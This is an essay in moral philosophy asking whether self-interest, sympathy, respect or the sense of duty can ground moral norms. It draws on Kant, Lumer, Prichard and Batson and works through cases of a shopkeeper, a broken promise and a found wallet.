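# Which motives can ground moral norms: sympathy, respect and motives that come from moral judgement

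## What it means for a motive to ground a moral norm

People follow moral norms from many motives. Some fear punishment or want a good reputation, some feel for the person they might harm, and some judge that an act is right. Psychologists and philosophers study these motives to explain why people keep promises and help strangers even when doing so is against their own interests. Philosophers also want to know whether any of these motives could justify having the norms. The motives vary far more than the norms do. Breakey observes that moral codes around the world require people to keep their word, to refrain from violence, theft and cheating, and to help those in need, while the motives people give include sympathy, prudence, honour, custom and faith.

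The best-known example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper could overcharge his inexperienced customers but does not. Where there is much trade, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so a child pays no more than anyone else. He serves people honestly, but his own interest requires it, and Kant sees no reason to think that he acts from honest principles or that he loves his customers too much to favour one over another.

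One can ask three different questions about this man.

**What explains his conduct?** This is a psychological question, and the answer is that he wants his customers to come back. One could test this by watching how he treats a traveller who will leave town by evening.

Kant thinks the shopkeeper does nothing wrong, but that his act has no moral worth. To explain Kant's view, Velleman compares him with another shopkeeper, who would prefer to shortchange his customers but gives correct change solely because cheating is forbidden. Kant's view is that this second shopkeeper's act does have moral worth.

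Suppose that the traders in a town are deciding whether to adopt a rule against overcharging people who don't know the prices, and one of them asks why he should agree. He could accept the reason that customers who trust the prices buy more, even if he doesn't think that fair dealing is right. Telling him that overcharging is wrong gives him no reason to agree unless he already accepts the norm, since that is what he doubts. So self-interest, though it earns a trader no moral credit, may provide a better justification for the norm, at least where customers find out that a trader has cheated them.

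The shopkeeper's motive has to be restated before it can ground a norm. A reputation for honesty wins the most customers from rivals when those rivals cheat, but a norm of fair dealing requires the rivals to be honest too. Each trader's stake in a market where customers trust everyone's prices could support the norm. This is an interest in cooperation, meaning a person's stake in the benefits of rules that others also follow.

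### Motives, norms and reasons

A motive is a state of an agent, such as a desire or an emotion, that moves the agent to act. According to the philosopher Christoph Lumer's *Altruismus* (2024), an agent who has a motive values something. As he plans, this valuation inclines him towards acts that might bring about what he values or prevent what he disvalues, and it then drives him as he carries out the act. A goal is the state of affairs that he sets out to achieve when he starts planning. Lumer illustrates the difference with a salesman whose goal is other people's good but whose motive is profit. The salesman really does aim at his customers' lasting satisfaction, because satisfied customers return and recommend him, and he charges them the highest price that morality still permits.

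A moral norm is a general requirement on conduct that a group treats as binding on its members. Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, but this is his own policy and he could drop it. A norm of fair dealing covers every trader in town, including those who would do better by cheating. Lumer (2015), in *Ethical arguments for moral principles*, uses the narrower notion of a social norm, a general way of behaving that nearly everyone in a community follows and whose breach brings punishment. Fear of punishment can keep a trader honest, but it doesn't give traders a reason to have this norm rather than another, since a group can attach punishments to almost any rule, including a bad one.

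Reasons also come in two sorts. A motivating reason is the consideration somebody acts on, and a justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a norm. Scarano (2002), in *Motivation*, points out that people who ask why somebody did something often expect to hear good reasons, which they can then criticise. The same consideration can be a reason of both sorts, but it need not be. For instance, if the shopkeeper believes that his customers compare prices when none of them do, the belief still explains his conduct, but the supposed advantage does not count in favour of it.

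To ground a norm is to give people a reason to adopt and keep it that does not already assume the norm is right. A motive can help ground a norm if people have the motive, or would have it if they thought clearly and knew the facts, and if adopting the norm would help bring about what they value.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can meet this demand. *Why Be Moral?* (Himmelmann and Louden 2015) presents Dieter Birnbacher's dilemma about cases in which morality conflicts with other things a person wants. If we offer moral reasons for putting morality first, we beg the question. If we offer other reasons, Birnbacher thinks, they will persuade only someone who already values morality highly. The second half of the dilemma is convincing only if the justification has to show that morality takes priority in every conflict. A trader who wants steady custom can see some reason for a norm of fair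 dealing even if he doesn't already care about morality. But he may well lack a reason to follow the norm when cheating is more profitable, so Birnbacher's doubt still applies to those cases.

Peter Schaber, in the same collection, holds that whatever justifies a moral principle is already the reason for following it, so nobody can accept that a principle is justified and still sensibly ask why he should follow it. He therefore rejects the idea that moral philosophers must first establish the right principles and then find reasons for following them. If Schaber is right, an argument that gives people no reason to keep a norm has failed to justify that norm. This leaves open whether the reason must also be able to motivate them.

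### Two theses called internalism

Philosophers use the word "internalism" for several claims that tie morality to motivation. Two of them are easy to confuse here.

Judgement internalism is the thesis that nobody can sincerely judge an act right and remain wholly unmoved to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the everyday experience behind this thesis. A woman who judges it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger will ordinarily feel some pull towards keeping the promise. If she changes her mind, the pull ordinarily shifts to helping the stranger. Judgement internalists hold that this link is necessary, not just usual. They need not claim that the pull is strong, so weakness of will is no objection to their view. A harder case for them is the amoralist, an apparently rational, strong-willed person who makes moral judgements but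 is indifferent to them.

Internalism about justification holds that a justification must be able to motivate the rational, informed person it is addressed to. Lumer makes this one of his conditions for justifying moral principles. If such a person has good grounds for accepting the justification, he must be at least somewhat motivated to adopt and observe the principle. Bernard Williams holds a closely related view about reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is roughly that a consideration is no reason for a person to act if it cannot motivate him, given his desires and attitudes.

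One can hold either thesis without the other. Suppose a trader says that overcharging a child is wrong but has no motivation to charge the fair price. A judgement internalist has to deny that he sincerely makes the judgement. Someone who accepts that he is sincere thereby rejects judgement internalism, but can still be an internalist about justification. She will say that repeating "it is wrong" does nothing to justify the norm to him, whereas showing him what he stands to gain from a trustworthy market does, because he wants the gain.

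Now suppose instead that the trader follows every step of the case against overcharging, makes no logical mistakes and knows everything about his trade, but never judges that overcharging is wrong and isn't moved by anything in the case. This example is consistent with judgement internalism, which concerns only people who make the judgement. A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, can accept judgement internalism and also hold that those facts justify the norm, whether or not this trader can be brought to see it. She then rejects internalism about justification. She could try to keep it by calling the trader uninformed because he is missing a moral fact. But this defines "informed" in a way that assumes the disputed conclusion, and it gives the trader no more reason to adopt the norm than he had before.

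The difference matters most for the sense of duty. If judgement internalism is true, everyone who judges overcharging wrong has some motive to avoid it. This does not show that the motive can ground the norm, because judgement internalism applies only to people who have made the judgement, and the trader who doubts the norm has not yet made it.

### Where the question comes from

Himmelmann and Louden count Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, among the thinkers who still do most to inspire the view that enlightened self-interest is both the source of morality and the motive for it. David Hume in the eighteenth century and Arthur Schopenhauer in the nineteenth built morality on sympathy, an emotion about another's good or bad condition that one feels on the other's account. Lumer lists both men among the classical defenders of psychological altruism, the view that people sometimes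 want the good of others for its own sake. Lumer also notes that Schopenhauer would not call an act moral if the agent pursued any self-interested goal alongside the good of the other person.

Kant rejected both foundations. He describes people so sympathetic by temperament that they delight in spreading joy, and says that their kindness, like acts done from love of honour, deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. He also argues that a moral law must hold for every rational being, so its ground cannot lie in human nature. A precept that rests on experience, even if only for its motive, can be a practical rule but never a moral law. So for Kant, a motive such as sympathy can neither give an act moral worth nor ground an obligation. He replaces it with respect for the law. Respect is still not quite the foundation of morality, because, as Sverdlik reads him, Kant treats it as an effect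 within us of our moral freedom, while the law itself comes from reason.

Kant also objects, more practically, that motives other than the moral one occasionally produce lawful acts but more often produce unlawful ones. Pure reason cannot settle this, because it is a claim about how often things happen. In a busy market with watchful customers, self-interest might keep a shopkeeper honest for a lifetime. Kant's worry is more plausible where buyers are ignorant or passing through.

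This dispute between feeling and reason has continued along much the same lines. *Ethik auf der Grundlage von Gefühl oder Vernunft?* describes two parties. One holds that altruistic conduct comes from moral feelings and that principles founded on reason alone make no difference in practice. The other grants at most that feelings such as sympathy help to explain why people act, and denies that they are of any use for grounding moral judgements or principles.

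According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief motivates someone only when joined by a desire or some similar state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as probably still the dominant view, though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, among others, reject it and hold that a moral belief can itself give rise to motivation. If the Humeans are right, a justification that has to motivate must draw on desires or similar states that its audience has, so someone has to find out what those are. Kantians and Humeans disagree about whether justifications can motivate without relying on desires, and Lumer (2014), in *Morality in Times of Naturalising the Mind*, regards this as mostly a question for the psychology of decision. Psychology can show which considerations motivate people, but whether a justification has to motivate them at all is a philosophical question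 that experiments cannot settle.

### Lumer's thesis

In 2002 Lumer proposed that interest in cooperation can justify moral norms, and so can what he calls motives close to morality, such as sympathy and respect, which favour moral conduct without coming from a moral judgement. In his view, motives that do come from moral judgements, such as the sense of duty, cannot justify moral norms.

The thesis reverses Kant's ranking of the shopkeepers. Kant gives moral credit only to the reluctant man who gives correct change only because cheating is forbidden, but this motive cannot help to justify the norm he follows. An interest much like that of the shopkeeper who wants to attract customers can help to justify it, even though Kant gives that shopkeeper no moral credit.

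The thesis could fail from either side. Sympathy, respect or the interest in cooperation might turn out to support norms too weak or too partial to count as a morality. Or a motive that comes from moral judgement might, after all, give a reason to somebody who does not yet accept the norm. Testing it takes the following steps:

1. State what a justification of a moral norm has to achieve.
2. Sort the motives from which people keep moral norms.
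3. Test each kind in turn: self-interest and the interest in cooperation, then sympathy (with a worked calculation of how one might get from sympathy to a norm), then respect, then the motives that come from moral judgement.
4. Check the result against how people learn morality.
5. Ask whether the conduct of a trained AI system could rest on any of these grounds.

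## Setting the conditions a justification must meet

An ordinary argument aims at a belief, such as that a bridge is unsafe. Someone who justifies a moral norm, which is not a belief, wants others to adopt it and live by it. Lumer combines the two aims by arguing that the norm has a certain property. Whoever follows the argument gains a justified belief that it does. But most properties of a norm, such as being old or easy to remember, give nobody a reason to adopt it. Lumer therefore needs conditions for choosing the right property, and he finds them by asking where rival kinds of justification go wrong.

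### Motivation, stability and function

The motivation condition applies internalism about justification to this thesis. It requires that believing the thesis on good grounds move a rational, informed person at least somewhat. Lumer reaches this condition by criticising moral realism. He argues that even if values existed in the world as colours and electrons do, we would know of one more layer of reality and still not know how to behave towards it. He also argues that some truths about a norm have to matter more than others and that, feelings aside, only a connection with our motives can make them matter. The condition is weak, because a justification can meet it even if the people who accept it often give in to temptation.

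The stability condition requires the motive to survive any further true information. A child who believes that liars' noses grow has a motive not to lie, but she loses it once she tells a lie and sees in the mirror that her nose is unchanged. Without this condition, a justification could succeed by keeping people ignorant. Lumer derives the condition from his criticism of intuitionism, the method of basing norms on moral intuitions. He objects that intuitions come from a long upbringing shaped by culture and emotion, that citing one's own intuitions begs the question, and that new information can always unsettle them. Nobody has all the true information, so in practice we can only have good grounds for expecting a motive to last.

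The function condition is that the norms must fulfil the purpose of morality. Lumer derives it from a criticism of game-theoretic justifications, which try to show that moral conduct is each person's best strategy because cooperation can leave everyone better off. He grants that these justifications give people a stable motive, but objects that they support only a minimal business ethics. They don't protect vulnerable people who have nothing to offer in return, and they provide no standard for calling a deal unjust when everyone who took part in it benefited. If Lumer is right, the interest in cooperation cannot ground a whole morality alone, although his 2002 thesis lists it among the grounds.

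### What morality is for

The function condition has little content without an account of what morality is for. Lumer proposes two ways to find out. One can collect the purposes that people, especially moral reformers, have had in mind and combine the best of them into a coherent ideal. Or one can work out, as an engineer would, which function would make morality most valuable to everyone who has to live with it.

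He offers his own answer as a hypothesis, and only for a morality that binds a whole society, not for one person's private code. Such a morality gives people a shared standard of value for assessing public measures, planning joint projects and settling conflicts of interest by agreement. In his view, norms are a means to what this standard counts as valuable, and people justify a norm by showing that it produces more of that value than the other norms they could realistically have.

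A shared standard can settle a dispute only if the people on both sides get roughly the same result when they apply it. This is why Lumer requires subject universality, which he calls "subject universalism": nearly everyone values the same things in nearly the same way. He states it as a condition on ratios. For nearly all people *i* and *j*, and for any two things *p* and *q*,

U*i*(*p*) / U*i*(*q*) ≈ U*j*(*p*) / U*j*(*q*),

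where U*i*(*p*) is the value of *p* for person *i*. Suppose that Clara has a migraine and Dora has a mild headache. Adam puts the two at −6 and −2, while Bert puts them at −3 and −1. Adam cares twice as much as Bert, but both think Clara's migraine three times as bad as Dora's headache, so they can agree on whom to help first. They can also agree that relieving four people like Dora does more good than relieving Clara, which they could not work out if they agreed only on the order.

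The formula needs an added condition, because a sadist who values the two pains at +6 and +2 also gets a ratio of three. Lumer's explanation in words excludes him by requiring that if Clara's condition is better than Dora's for Adam, it is also better for Bert.

Most of what people value fails this test. Adam's headache, for example, is bad mainly for Adam and leaves Bert more or less indifferent. Lumer therefore divides each person's good into components, such as immediate pleasure and pain, money, and the effect on the person's feelings of compassion, and looks for those that nearly everyone shares. The moral value of a thing is proportional to the sum of these shared components. These components can motivate each person, since they are part of that person's own good, and can also serve as a common standard. Lumer thinks they come mainly from the compassion and respect that people can expect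 to feel, which is an empirical claim and could turn out to be false.

People can agree in their moral judgements without being concerned for everyone their acts affect. The inhabitants of a village might all weigh each other's pains alike and give no weight to the pains of outsiders. They would satisfy subject universality among themselves, but not what Lumer calls "beneficiary universalism", which requires a standard to count everyone who can be well or badly off. He says that subject universality does not logically imply beneficiary universalism but does imply it in fact. This is plausible if the outsiders are among those who have to agree, since they are unlikely to accept that their own pains count for nothing. It is much less plausible if the villagers may decide whose agreement is needed.

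### A promise to a neighbour

One moral norm is that people keep their promises unless the other person releases them or keeping the promise would do serious harm. Tom has promised to drive his neighbour Ruth to hospital on Tuesday, and she has turned down another lift. On Monday a friend offers him a ticket to Tuesday's match. Tom starts to wonder why he should accept a norm of promise-keeping at all.

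Suppose everyone Tom trusts has told him that people who break promises fall ill. He has some grounds for believing it, and the belief moves him to keep his word. But the motive disappears when he learns that the belief is false, so this justification fails the stability condition.

Someone might instead tell Tom that people who feel let down stop doing favours. This is often true, and learning more needn't weaken it. But Ruth is about to move away and will never be able to do Tom a favour. The argument supports keeping promises to people who are useful or vengeful, which is only a small part of what we want from the norm. It also couldn't explain what is wrong when two landlords promise each other to hide the damp from their tenants and both keep their word.

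A third argument is that people arrange their lives around promises and suffer when others break them. Most people mind this at least a little, and if Tom does too, the argument meets the motivation condition. If he later discovered that Ruth had a second lift all along, he would care less about Tuesday, but the norm covers promises in general, and people would still rely on them. As for the function condition, two neighbours who disagree about Tom's conduct can appeal to the harm of letting people down, if they weigh this harm in much the same way. They can also use it to compare the norm with alternatives, such as a stricter norm that would require Tom to drive Ruth to hospital even if his own child had just been hurt.

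Tom's concern for people like Ruth may still be weaker than his wish to see the match. Lumer expects this to happen often, and his remedy is to back the norm with punishments. Suppose the match is worth 10 to Tom, his concern is worth 3, and avoiding the neighbours' disapproval is worth 8. His concern alone is not enough to outweigh the match, but the two reasons for keeping the promise add up to 11. Keeping it is now best for Tom, because the norm has changed the situation in which he chooses. The game theorists Lumer criticises take the situation as given and ask what is best for the agent in it, whereas he first designs a morality that may change the situation and then checks that keeping it is best for the agent.

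Promises to the dead are harder to account for. In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2010) mentions that the Oxford philosopher E. F. Carritt thought every right act must produce some satisfaction, and so questioned whether we have any duty to keep promises to the dead. A defender of the norm can reply that the living want to be sure others will carry out their wishes after their deaths, which supports a norm that covers such promises. This reply gives less support for keeping a promise that nobody else ever heard.

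### Prichard's objection

H. A. Prichard would reject everything that anyone has said to Tom so far. *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (Prichard 1912) describes a person who finds his obligations irksome and asks for a proof that he has them. Philosophers have often answered that meeting our obligations will make us happy. Prichard objects that this answer, even if it succeeds, "only makes us want to keep them" and gives us no reason to think that we ought to. He holds that an "ought" can follow only from another "ought". He thinks we recognise directly that we ought to return a kindness, much as we recognise that a three-sided figure must have three angles, and that the demand for a proof is illegitimate.

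Hurka finds three arguments behind this position. The first is that the moral "ought" is the only genuine one, so there is no other "ought" with which to ask why one ought to do what one morally ought to do. Hurka himself says that this settles nothing of substance. A follower of Hobbes could simply say that the supreme moral principle is that people should do whatever best satisfies their desires.

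The second argument concerns what we have most reason to believe. Suppose a man wants above all to be rich and could inherit a fortune by killing his cousin. Most of us are far more certain that he ought not to kill her than we are of any theory on which his desires decide what he ought to do. If the theory conflicts with the conviction, we should give up the theory. This is a good argument against someone who claims that duties exist only where they serve the agent's desires. It doesn't work for a person like Tom, who lacks the conviction it starts from. Prichard would say that Tom has not developed far enough morally or has overlooked some feature of his situation, but a defender of any norm could give Tom the same reply.

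The third argument is that outside justifications distort the duties they are meant to support. If Tom ought to drive Ruth to hospital because it will benefit him, Prichard thinks that Tom's duty is really to serve his own advantage and no longer concerns Ruth. Hurka thinks the argument needs only the weaker claim that such a justification gives the wrong explanation, since we believe that we ought to keep promises simply because they are promises. He applies the objection to any theory that starts from an essentially self-concerned agent, and he counts the theories of R. M. Hare, John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard as examples.

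Lumer's theory looks open to the same charge. In his contribution to *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri 2021), he equates the moral value of a person's well-being with the amount of sympathy others can expect to feel because of it, measured by how pleasant or unpleasant that sympathy is for them. On this view, Clara's migraine is morally bad because Adam and Bert find it unpleasant to think about. That seems to be the wrong explanation, since the migraine would be just as bad if no one ever heard of it. A defender could appeal instead to sympathetic people's desire that Clara not be in pain. This answers the charge better, but it gives up the idea that all the value lies in the sympathiser's own feelings.

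One can also reply that Prichard treats two questions as one. Copp (2010), in *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, imagines Aurelia on a crowded bus, next to an old man whose wallet is almost falling out of his pocket. She might ask whether morality really requires her to leave the wallet alone, or she might be sure that it does and ask whether this matters. Copp argues that Prichard shows at most that the first question is improper. Even that is doubtful, because a self-evident truth can still have a proof. Someone deciding whether to adopt a norm can likewise ask what reasons there are for having it, without asking for a proof that the duty already exists.

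The conclusion of a justification like Lumer's is a thesis about a norm, and believing that thesis motivates people. The justification never derives an "ought" from a desire, so it does not break Prichard's rule. For the same reason, it does not prove that Tom had a duty to keep his promise before anyone adopted the norm.

Prichard also left later philosophers with a dilemma, which Rieder (2015) sets out in Scanlon's version in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma*. Like Birnbacher's dilemma, it rules out moral reasons because they take for granted what they were supposed to explain. But it rules out other reasons, such as a person's own happiness, because they seem to be the wrong kind of incentive, not because they fail to persuade. Scanlon's own answer is the value of living with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Rieder thinks this value is already too moral to escape the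 first objection. He also denies that the dilemma is strict, because answers can be more or less informative and more or less relevant to morality. For instance, happiness is a more relevant answer than the exercise that good conduct might give one's facial muscles. Sympathy does fairly well on both counts, because it concerns the person whom the norm protects and someone can feel it without first judging that anything is wrong.

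### The realist's objection

A realist, who thinks that moral facts can justify a norm whether or not they move anyone, will say that a person who remains unmoved has a defect. She will also reject Lumer's comparison with colours and electrons, because a fact about what we ought to do settles how we should act, unlike a fact about electrons. According to The New York Review of Books, Scanlon regards the concept of a reason for or against doing or believing something as the irreducible core of all such thinking. On this view, moral facts are already about action, so they are relevant even without a connection to a motive.

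Lumer answers that people do not act on an ethics that fails to motivate them, and that ethicists can therefore ignore it. However, many beliefs are true and well supported even though they don't motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who judges that a certain antibiotic would best cure an infection and isn't moved either way. Lumer's point about practical effect explains why we might prefer a motivating justification, but it doesn't show that no other kind exists. His argument from relevance is better, though a realist can reply that reasons, not motives, make some truths about a norm matter more than others.

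Lumer also repeats J. L. Mackie's objections that moral facts independent of our desires would be very odd and that we would have no way of knowing them. If those objections succeed, realism is false and the realist has no justification to offer. Philosophers still disagree about them, but one can defend the motivation condition without settling that dispute, by treating the condition as part of what it takes to ground a norm. A realist who tells Tom that promise-breaking is wrong may be saying something true, but she has not given him a reason he could accept while still doubting the norm.

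### People who lack the motive

If a norm rests on a motive, it may seem not to bind anyone who lacks that motive. In *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, Eggers describes Hume's example of such a person, a "fancied monster" who has no concern for others. He would have no preference between a prosperous state of affairs and a harmful one if neither affected him, whereas we expect an ordinary person to choose the prosperous one. Ordinary people's concern for others may be so weak that it decides what they do only in artificial cases like this, but even a weak concern, which the monster lacks, is enough for the motivation condition.

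Lumer deals with such people by requiring agreement among "nearly all" members of a community. He has in mind special cases like psychopaths, whose values lack certain components. He admits that these exceptions cause problems, but adds that probably no theory with an empirical basis could do without them. The exceptions need a limit, because if we could leave out anyone who values things differently, any standard would have the agreement of everyone who remained. We need some sign that a person lacks the motive other than his disagreement with the rest of us. The exceptions also have to be rare. Many people care about their own group and hardly at all about strangers, and they may be a greater threat to the theory than Hume's monster.

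A norm can be "binding" in two senses. In the first, the members of a group can treat it as binding on everyone, and can blame or punish anyone who breaks it, whatever that person feels. The norm of promise-keeping binds the monster in this sense as much as it binds Tom. The others have good reason to enforce it, and the monster has good reason to comply if they do. In the second sense, a norm binds a person if he himself has a reason to want it. The monster may have one if he profits from other people's promises. If he has no such reason, the others can only make him comply, and they should admit that they have not justified the norm to him.

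A realist will say that the monster is mistaken about what he ought to do, which Lumer cannot say. The realist's account captures the common belief that moral requirements hold for everyone, but she is no better able than Lumer to persuade the monster, and not every realist claims to be. Rieder notes that Scanlon does not try to find a reason to be moral that would convince every individual.

### What changes without the motivation condition

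Dropping the motivation condition would also remove the stability condition as Lumer states it, since that condition requires a motive to last. The stability condition could be restated to require that the grounds for believing a norm is right hold up when we learn more. The function condition could stay as it is.

The verdicts on sympathy and respect would then change most. Sympathy and respect could still help people keep norms, perhaps very well, but no justification would need them. A realist could cite the wrongness of breaking promises and leave it to psychologists to discover what makes people keep them. The interest in cooperation would likewise no longer be a ground. Nor would the monster be an exception, since the justification would not depend on anything he lacks.

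Dropping the motivation condition would strengthen the case for the sense of duty. Lumer's argument for excluding it depends on our owing a reason to people who don't yet accept the norm. If a norm can have a justification that moves nobody, their doubts no longer count against it, and a woman who keeps a promise because she judges it right may be responding to the fact that justifies the norm. Even then, that fact would justify the norm, rather than her motive. Only the verdict on fear of punishment would stay the same, because it never depended on the motivation condition.

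## Sorting the motives for moral conduct

Someone finds a wallet on a park bench, with 200 euros and the owner's address in it, and returns it with nothing missing. People do this for many reasons, and the act alone doesn't show which one moved the finder. Lumer, following his 2002 paper, sorts the motives for conduct that conforms to morality into six groups.

### Lumer's six groups

Amoral motives lead to moral conduct only by accident. Lumer's example is people who choose a caring profession for the salary, the feeling of power or the chance to prove they are good at organising. A finder has an amoral motive if he returns the wallet because he is curious to see inside the owner's house.

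Some people help to avoid the trouble that another person's distress causes them. They can't stand blood, or other people's misery embarrasses them, or they depend on the person in need and fear for their own future. Suppose the finder sees the owner searching the park in tears and hands over the wallet because he can't bear to watch. Denham, in *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, calls such discomfort empathic distress when it comes from sharing the other person's feelings. Someone who feels it wants to end his own discomfort, and he can often do that without helping. People change the channel to avoid pictures of refugees, and the finder could leave the park.

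Motives of rational cooperation include the exchange of favours, the wish for social rewards and the fear of punishment, so the group is wider than the interest in cooperation. One person may return a wallet he found because he is afraid that the neighbours saw him pick it up. Another may return it because he might lose his own some day and wants to live in a town where people return wallets. Both motives belong to the group, but only the second person has a stake in the norm itself.

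People with self-transcendent motives care about something beyond themselves, such as a person they love, a work or a group. Lumer lists love, affection and liking; the wish to create something, which for him includes bringing up children; and identification with a group and pride in its culture. One finder returns the wallet because the owner is her friend. Another set up the local lost-property office and wants it to succeed. A third wants the owner, who is a visitor, to think well of her village.

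Sympathy, respect and the goodwill that people feel when they are happy are motives close to morality. Lumer calls them universalistic, and people can indeed have them towards complete strangers. Someone who finds lost money may feel sympathy because she imagines how worried the owner must be. Out of respect, she may treat the money as the owner's to spend, whoever he is. Or she may feel goodwill towards everybody because she has just heard that she got the job she wanted.

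The last group contains moral motives in the narrow sense, those that come from moral judgement. In Lumer's account, a moral judgement causes a feeling, such as indignation, shame or a sense of one's own worth, and the feeling moves the person to act. A finder with such a motive judges that keeping the wallet would be theft and feels ashamed at the thought.

### Three changes to the case

We can see what each motive depends on by changing the case. In the first version, nobody could ever find out that the finder kept the wallet. In the second, the owner is so rich he wouldn't miss the money. In the third, the finder comes to think the norm is mistaken and people may keep what they find, but her beliefs about the owner stay the same.

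| Finder's motive | Nobody could find out | The owner is rich | The finder thinks the norm mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about the house | Returns it | Returns it, perhaps more eagerly | Returns it |
| Discomfort at the owner's tears | Returns it or walks away, whichever is easier | Returns it or walks away, if the owner is still upset | Returns it or walks away |
| Fear of punishment, or an interest in cooperation | Probably keeps it | Returns it | Returns it if others still enforce or keep the norm |
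| Friendship with the owner | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it |
| Wish for the lost-property office to succeed | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it if she still cares about the office |
| Pride in the village | Returns it, since the visitor would notice his loss | Returns it | Returns it if the visitor would think badly of the village otherwise |
| Sympathy | Returns it | May keep the money | Returns it |
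| Respect for the owner | Returns it | Returns it | Depends on what her respect consists in |
| Happy mood | Returns it while the mood lasts | Returns it while the mood lasts | Returns it while the mood lasts |
| Judgement that keeping it is theft | Returns it | Returns it | Loses her motive |

The curious finder returns the wallet in all three versions, just as the friend does, though nobody would call his motive moral. So we can't use these changes to rank the motives. His motive depends on the owner's home, which is the same in all three versions, and he might keep the wallet if the owner lived in a dull block of flats.

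The owner's being rich matters most to the sympathetic finder. She might post back the cards and family photographs, which he would miss, but keep the 200 euros, which he wouldn't. The respectful finder has no such reason to treat the photographs and the money differently. If the wallet belonged to a poor man and was nearly empty, the sympathetic finder might add a banknote, but respect would not lead anyone to do that. In his contribution to the volume edited by Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri, Lumer observes that respect moves people to defend what they respect but not to create or improve it.

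### Where the moral judgement comes in

Moral motives in the narrow sense arise from a moral judgement, while motives close to morality, such as sympathy, do not need one. A person who finds a wallet may think of the owner's worry, feel for him and return it. A finder who is ashamed at the thought of stealing must first judge that keeping the wallet would be stealing. Both act on a feeling, so the distinction is not between feeling and reason.

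*Moralische Motivation* similarly defines a person as morally motivated exactly when her moral judgement, or a moral fact, makes her intend to act accordingly. For example, Sarah believes it is moral to give part of her income to good causes, and this belief moves her to donate every month. Humeans would add that Sarah must also want to donate, and Lumer puts a feeling between the judgement and the act, but on all these views she would not have this motive without her judgement.

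Moral judgements can also affect sympathy. If the finder learns that the owner got his money by cheating pensioners, she may stop feeling sorry for him. Sympathy is therefore less independent of people's moral views than the table suggests, though hers still isn't a moral motive, since no judgement was needed to produce it.

Respect is harder to classify. The respectful finder may have an attitude towards the owner that stops her from treating his things as hers, and she could keep this attitude after giving up the norm about lost property. But perhaps her respect is the judgement that it is wrong to take what belongs to others. In that case it is a moral motive, as Kant's respect for the law may also be.

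### Batson's four motives

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, known for his experiments on altruism, sorts motives by their ultimate goals. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) defines an ultimate goal as whatever the person is seeking for its own sake at the time. An instrumental goal is only a step towards the ultimate one. If an executive supports a new cycle path to improve his public image, the path is an instrumental goal, and he will probably lose interest in it if he finds an easier way to look good.

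The ultimate goal of egoism is one's own welfare. Altruism aims at the welfare of one or more other individuals, collectivism at the welfare of a group, and principlism at upholding a moral principle such as justice. Batson and his co-authors wanted to know which of these a mayor could rely on to get people to act for the common good, and they found a weakness in each:

- Egoism is powerful and easy to arouse, but it lasts only as long as the common good serves the person's own. A student who volunteers at a nursing home for the sake of her CV has reached her goal the first time she walks in.
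- Altruism can be powerful too, but people feel most for friends, relatives and those who resemble them. A father who organises a baseball team for his daughter may stop when she takes up tennis.
- Collectivism is directed at the common good itself, but often only at the good of one's own group. When people thought of AIDS as a gay disease, many outside the gay community felt little inclination to help.
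- Principlism extends to everybody, but the motive often seems weak, because people easily persuade themselves that a principle doesn't apply to the case in hand.

Batson and colleagues are not sure that principlism is a separate motive. People may uphold principles only to avoid blaming themselves or to think well of themselves, which would make their ultimate goal egoistic.

Batson's motives only partly match Lumer's groups. Curiosity about the house, discomfort at the owner's tears and fear of the neighbours all count as egoism for Batson, while friendship and sympathy count as altruism. Lumer and Batson both use the word "collectivism", but Batson and his co-authors include concern for a group one doesn't belong to, such as the homeless. Respect has no obvious place among Batson's four motives, because the respectful finder need not be trying to make the owner better off or have a principle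 in mind.

The two classifications conflict most over someone who returns the wallet to avoid feeling guilty. Lumer's scheme counts this as a moral motive because her guilt would come from a moral judgement, whereas Batson and his co-authors call it egoistic because she wants to spare herself a bad feeling. Batson argues similarly in an exchange about experiments in behavioural economics, published by the National Humanities Center (2009). Behavioural economists call participants altruistic if they act against their material interest, but Batson thinks such participants may be trying to win approval or think well of themselves, which he counts as egoistic even when it costs them money.

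Both descriptions of the guilty finder can be correct, because one concerns the origin of her motive and the other concerns her goal. The origin matters for grounding a norm, since her guilt, like the sense of duty, depends on already accepting the norm. The goal matters for predicting what she will do. If she only wants to avoid guilt, she could tell herself that the owner was careless and deserved to lose the money. That would spare her the guilt just as well as returning the wallet, but it would not satisfy someone whose ultimate goal was to do right by the owner.

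### Many motives for the same duties

Breakey (2018), in *Same duties, different motives*, argues that the facts support "moral motive pluralism", his name for the combination of shared duties and varied motives. These classifications might instead suggest that one motive is the true moral motive and the others are substitutes. He focuses on what he calls proximate motives, which are lasting and support all of a person's moral conduct. If Amy's proximate motive is empathy, for example, it moves her to keep promises and repay debts as well as to comfort people. She can notice that empathy moves her, and she thinks that a proper justification of her duties must have something to do with it.

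Breakey draws on three kinds of evidence. In the history of philosophy, writers have argued more about motives than about duties. Breakey points out that in the *Groundwork*, Kant never accuses rival theories of getting our duties wrong but repeatedly attacks the motives they propose. Across cultures, versions of the Golden Rule appear in Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Jain and Confucian teaching, but people's stated reasons for following such rules range from chivalry to the fear of breaking a taboo. In psychology, studies in the tradition of James Rest have found similar moral reasoning across the world but no comparable agreement about what moves people to act on it.

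Breakey accepts that the agreement on shared duties may cover only how people treat their peers, because many societies have approved of mistreating foreigners, slaves, infidels and women. He also accepts that some modern societies lacked even these duties toward peers, and gives Nazi Germany as a plausible example.

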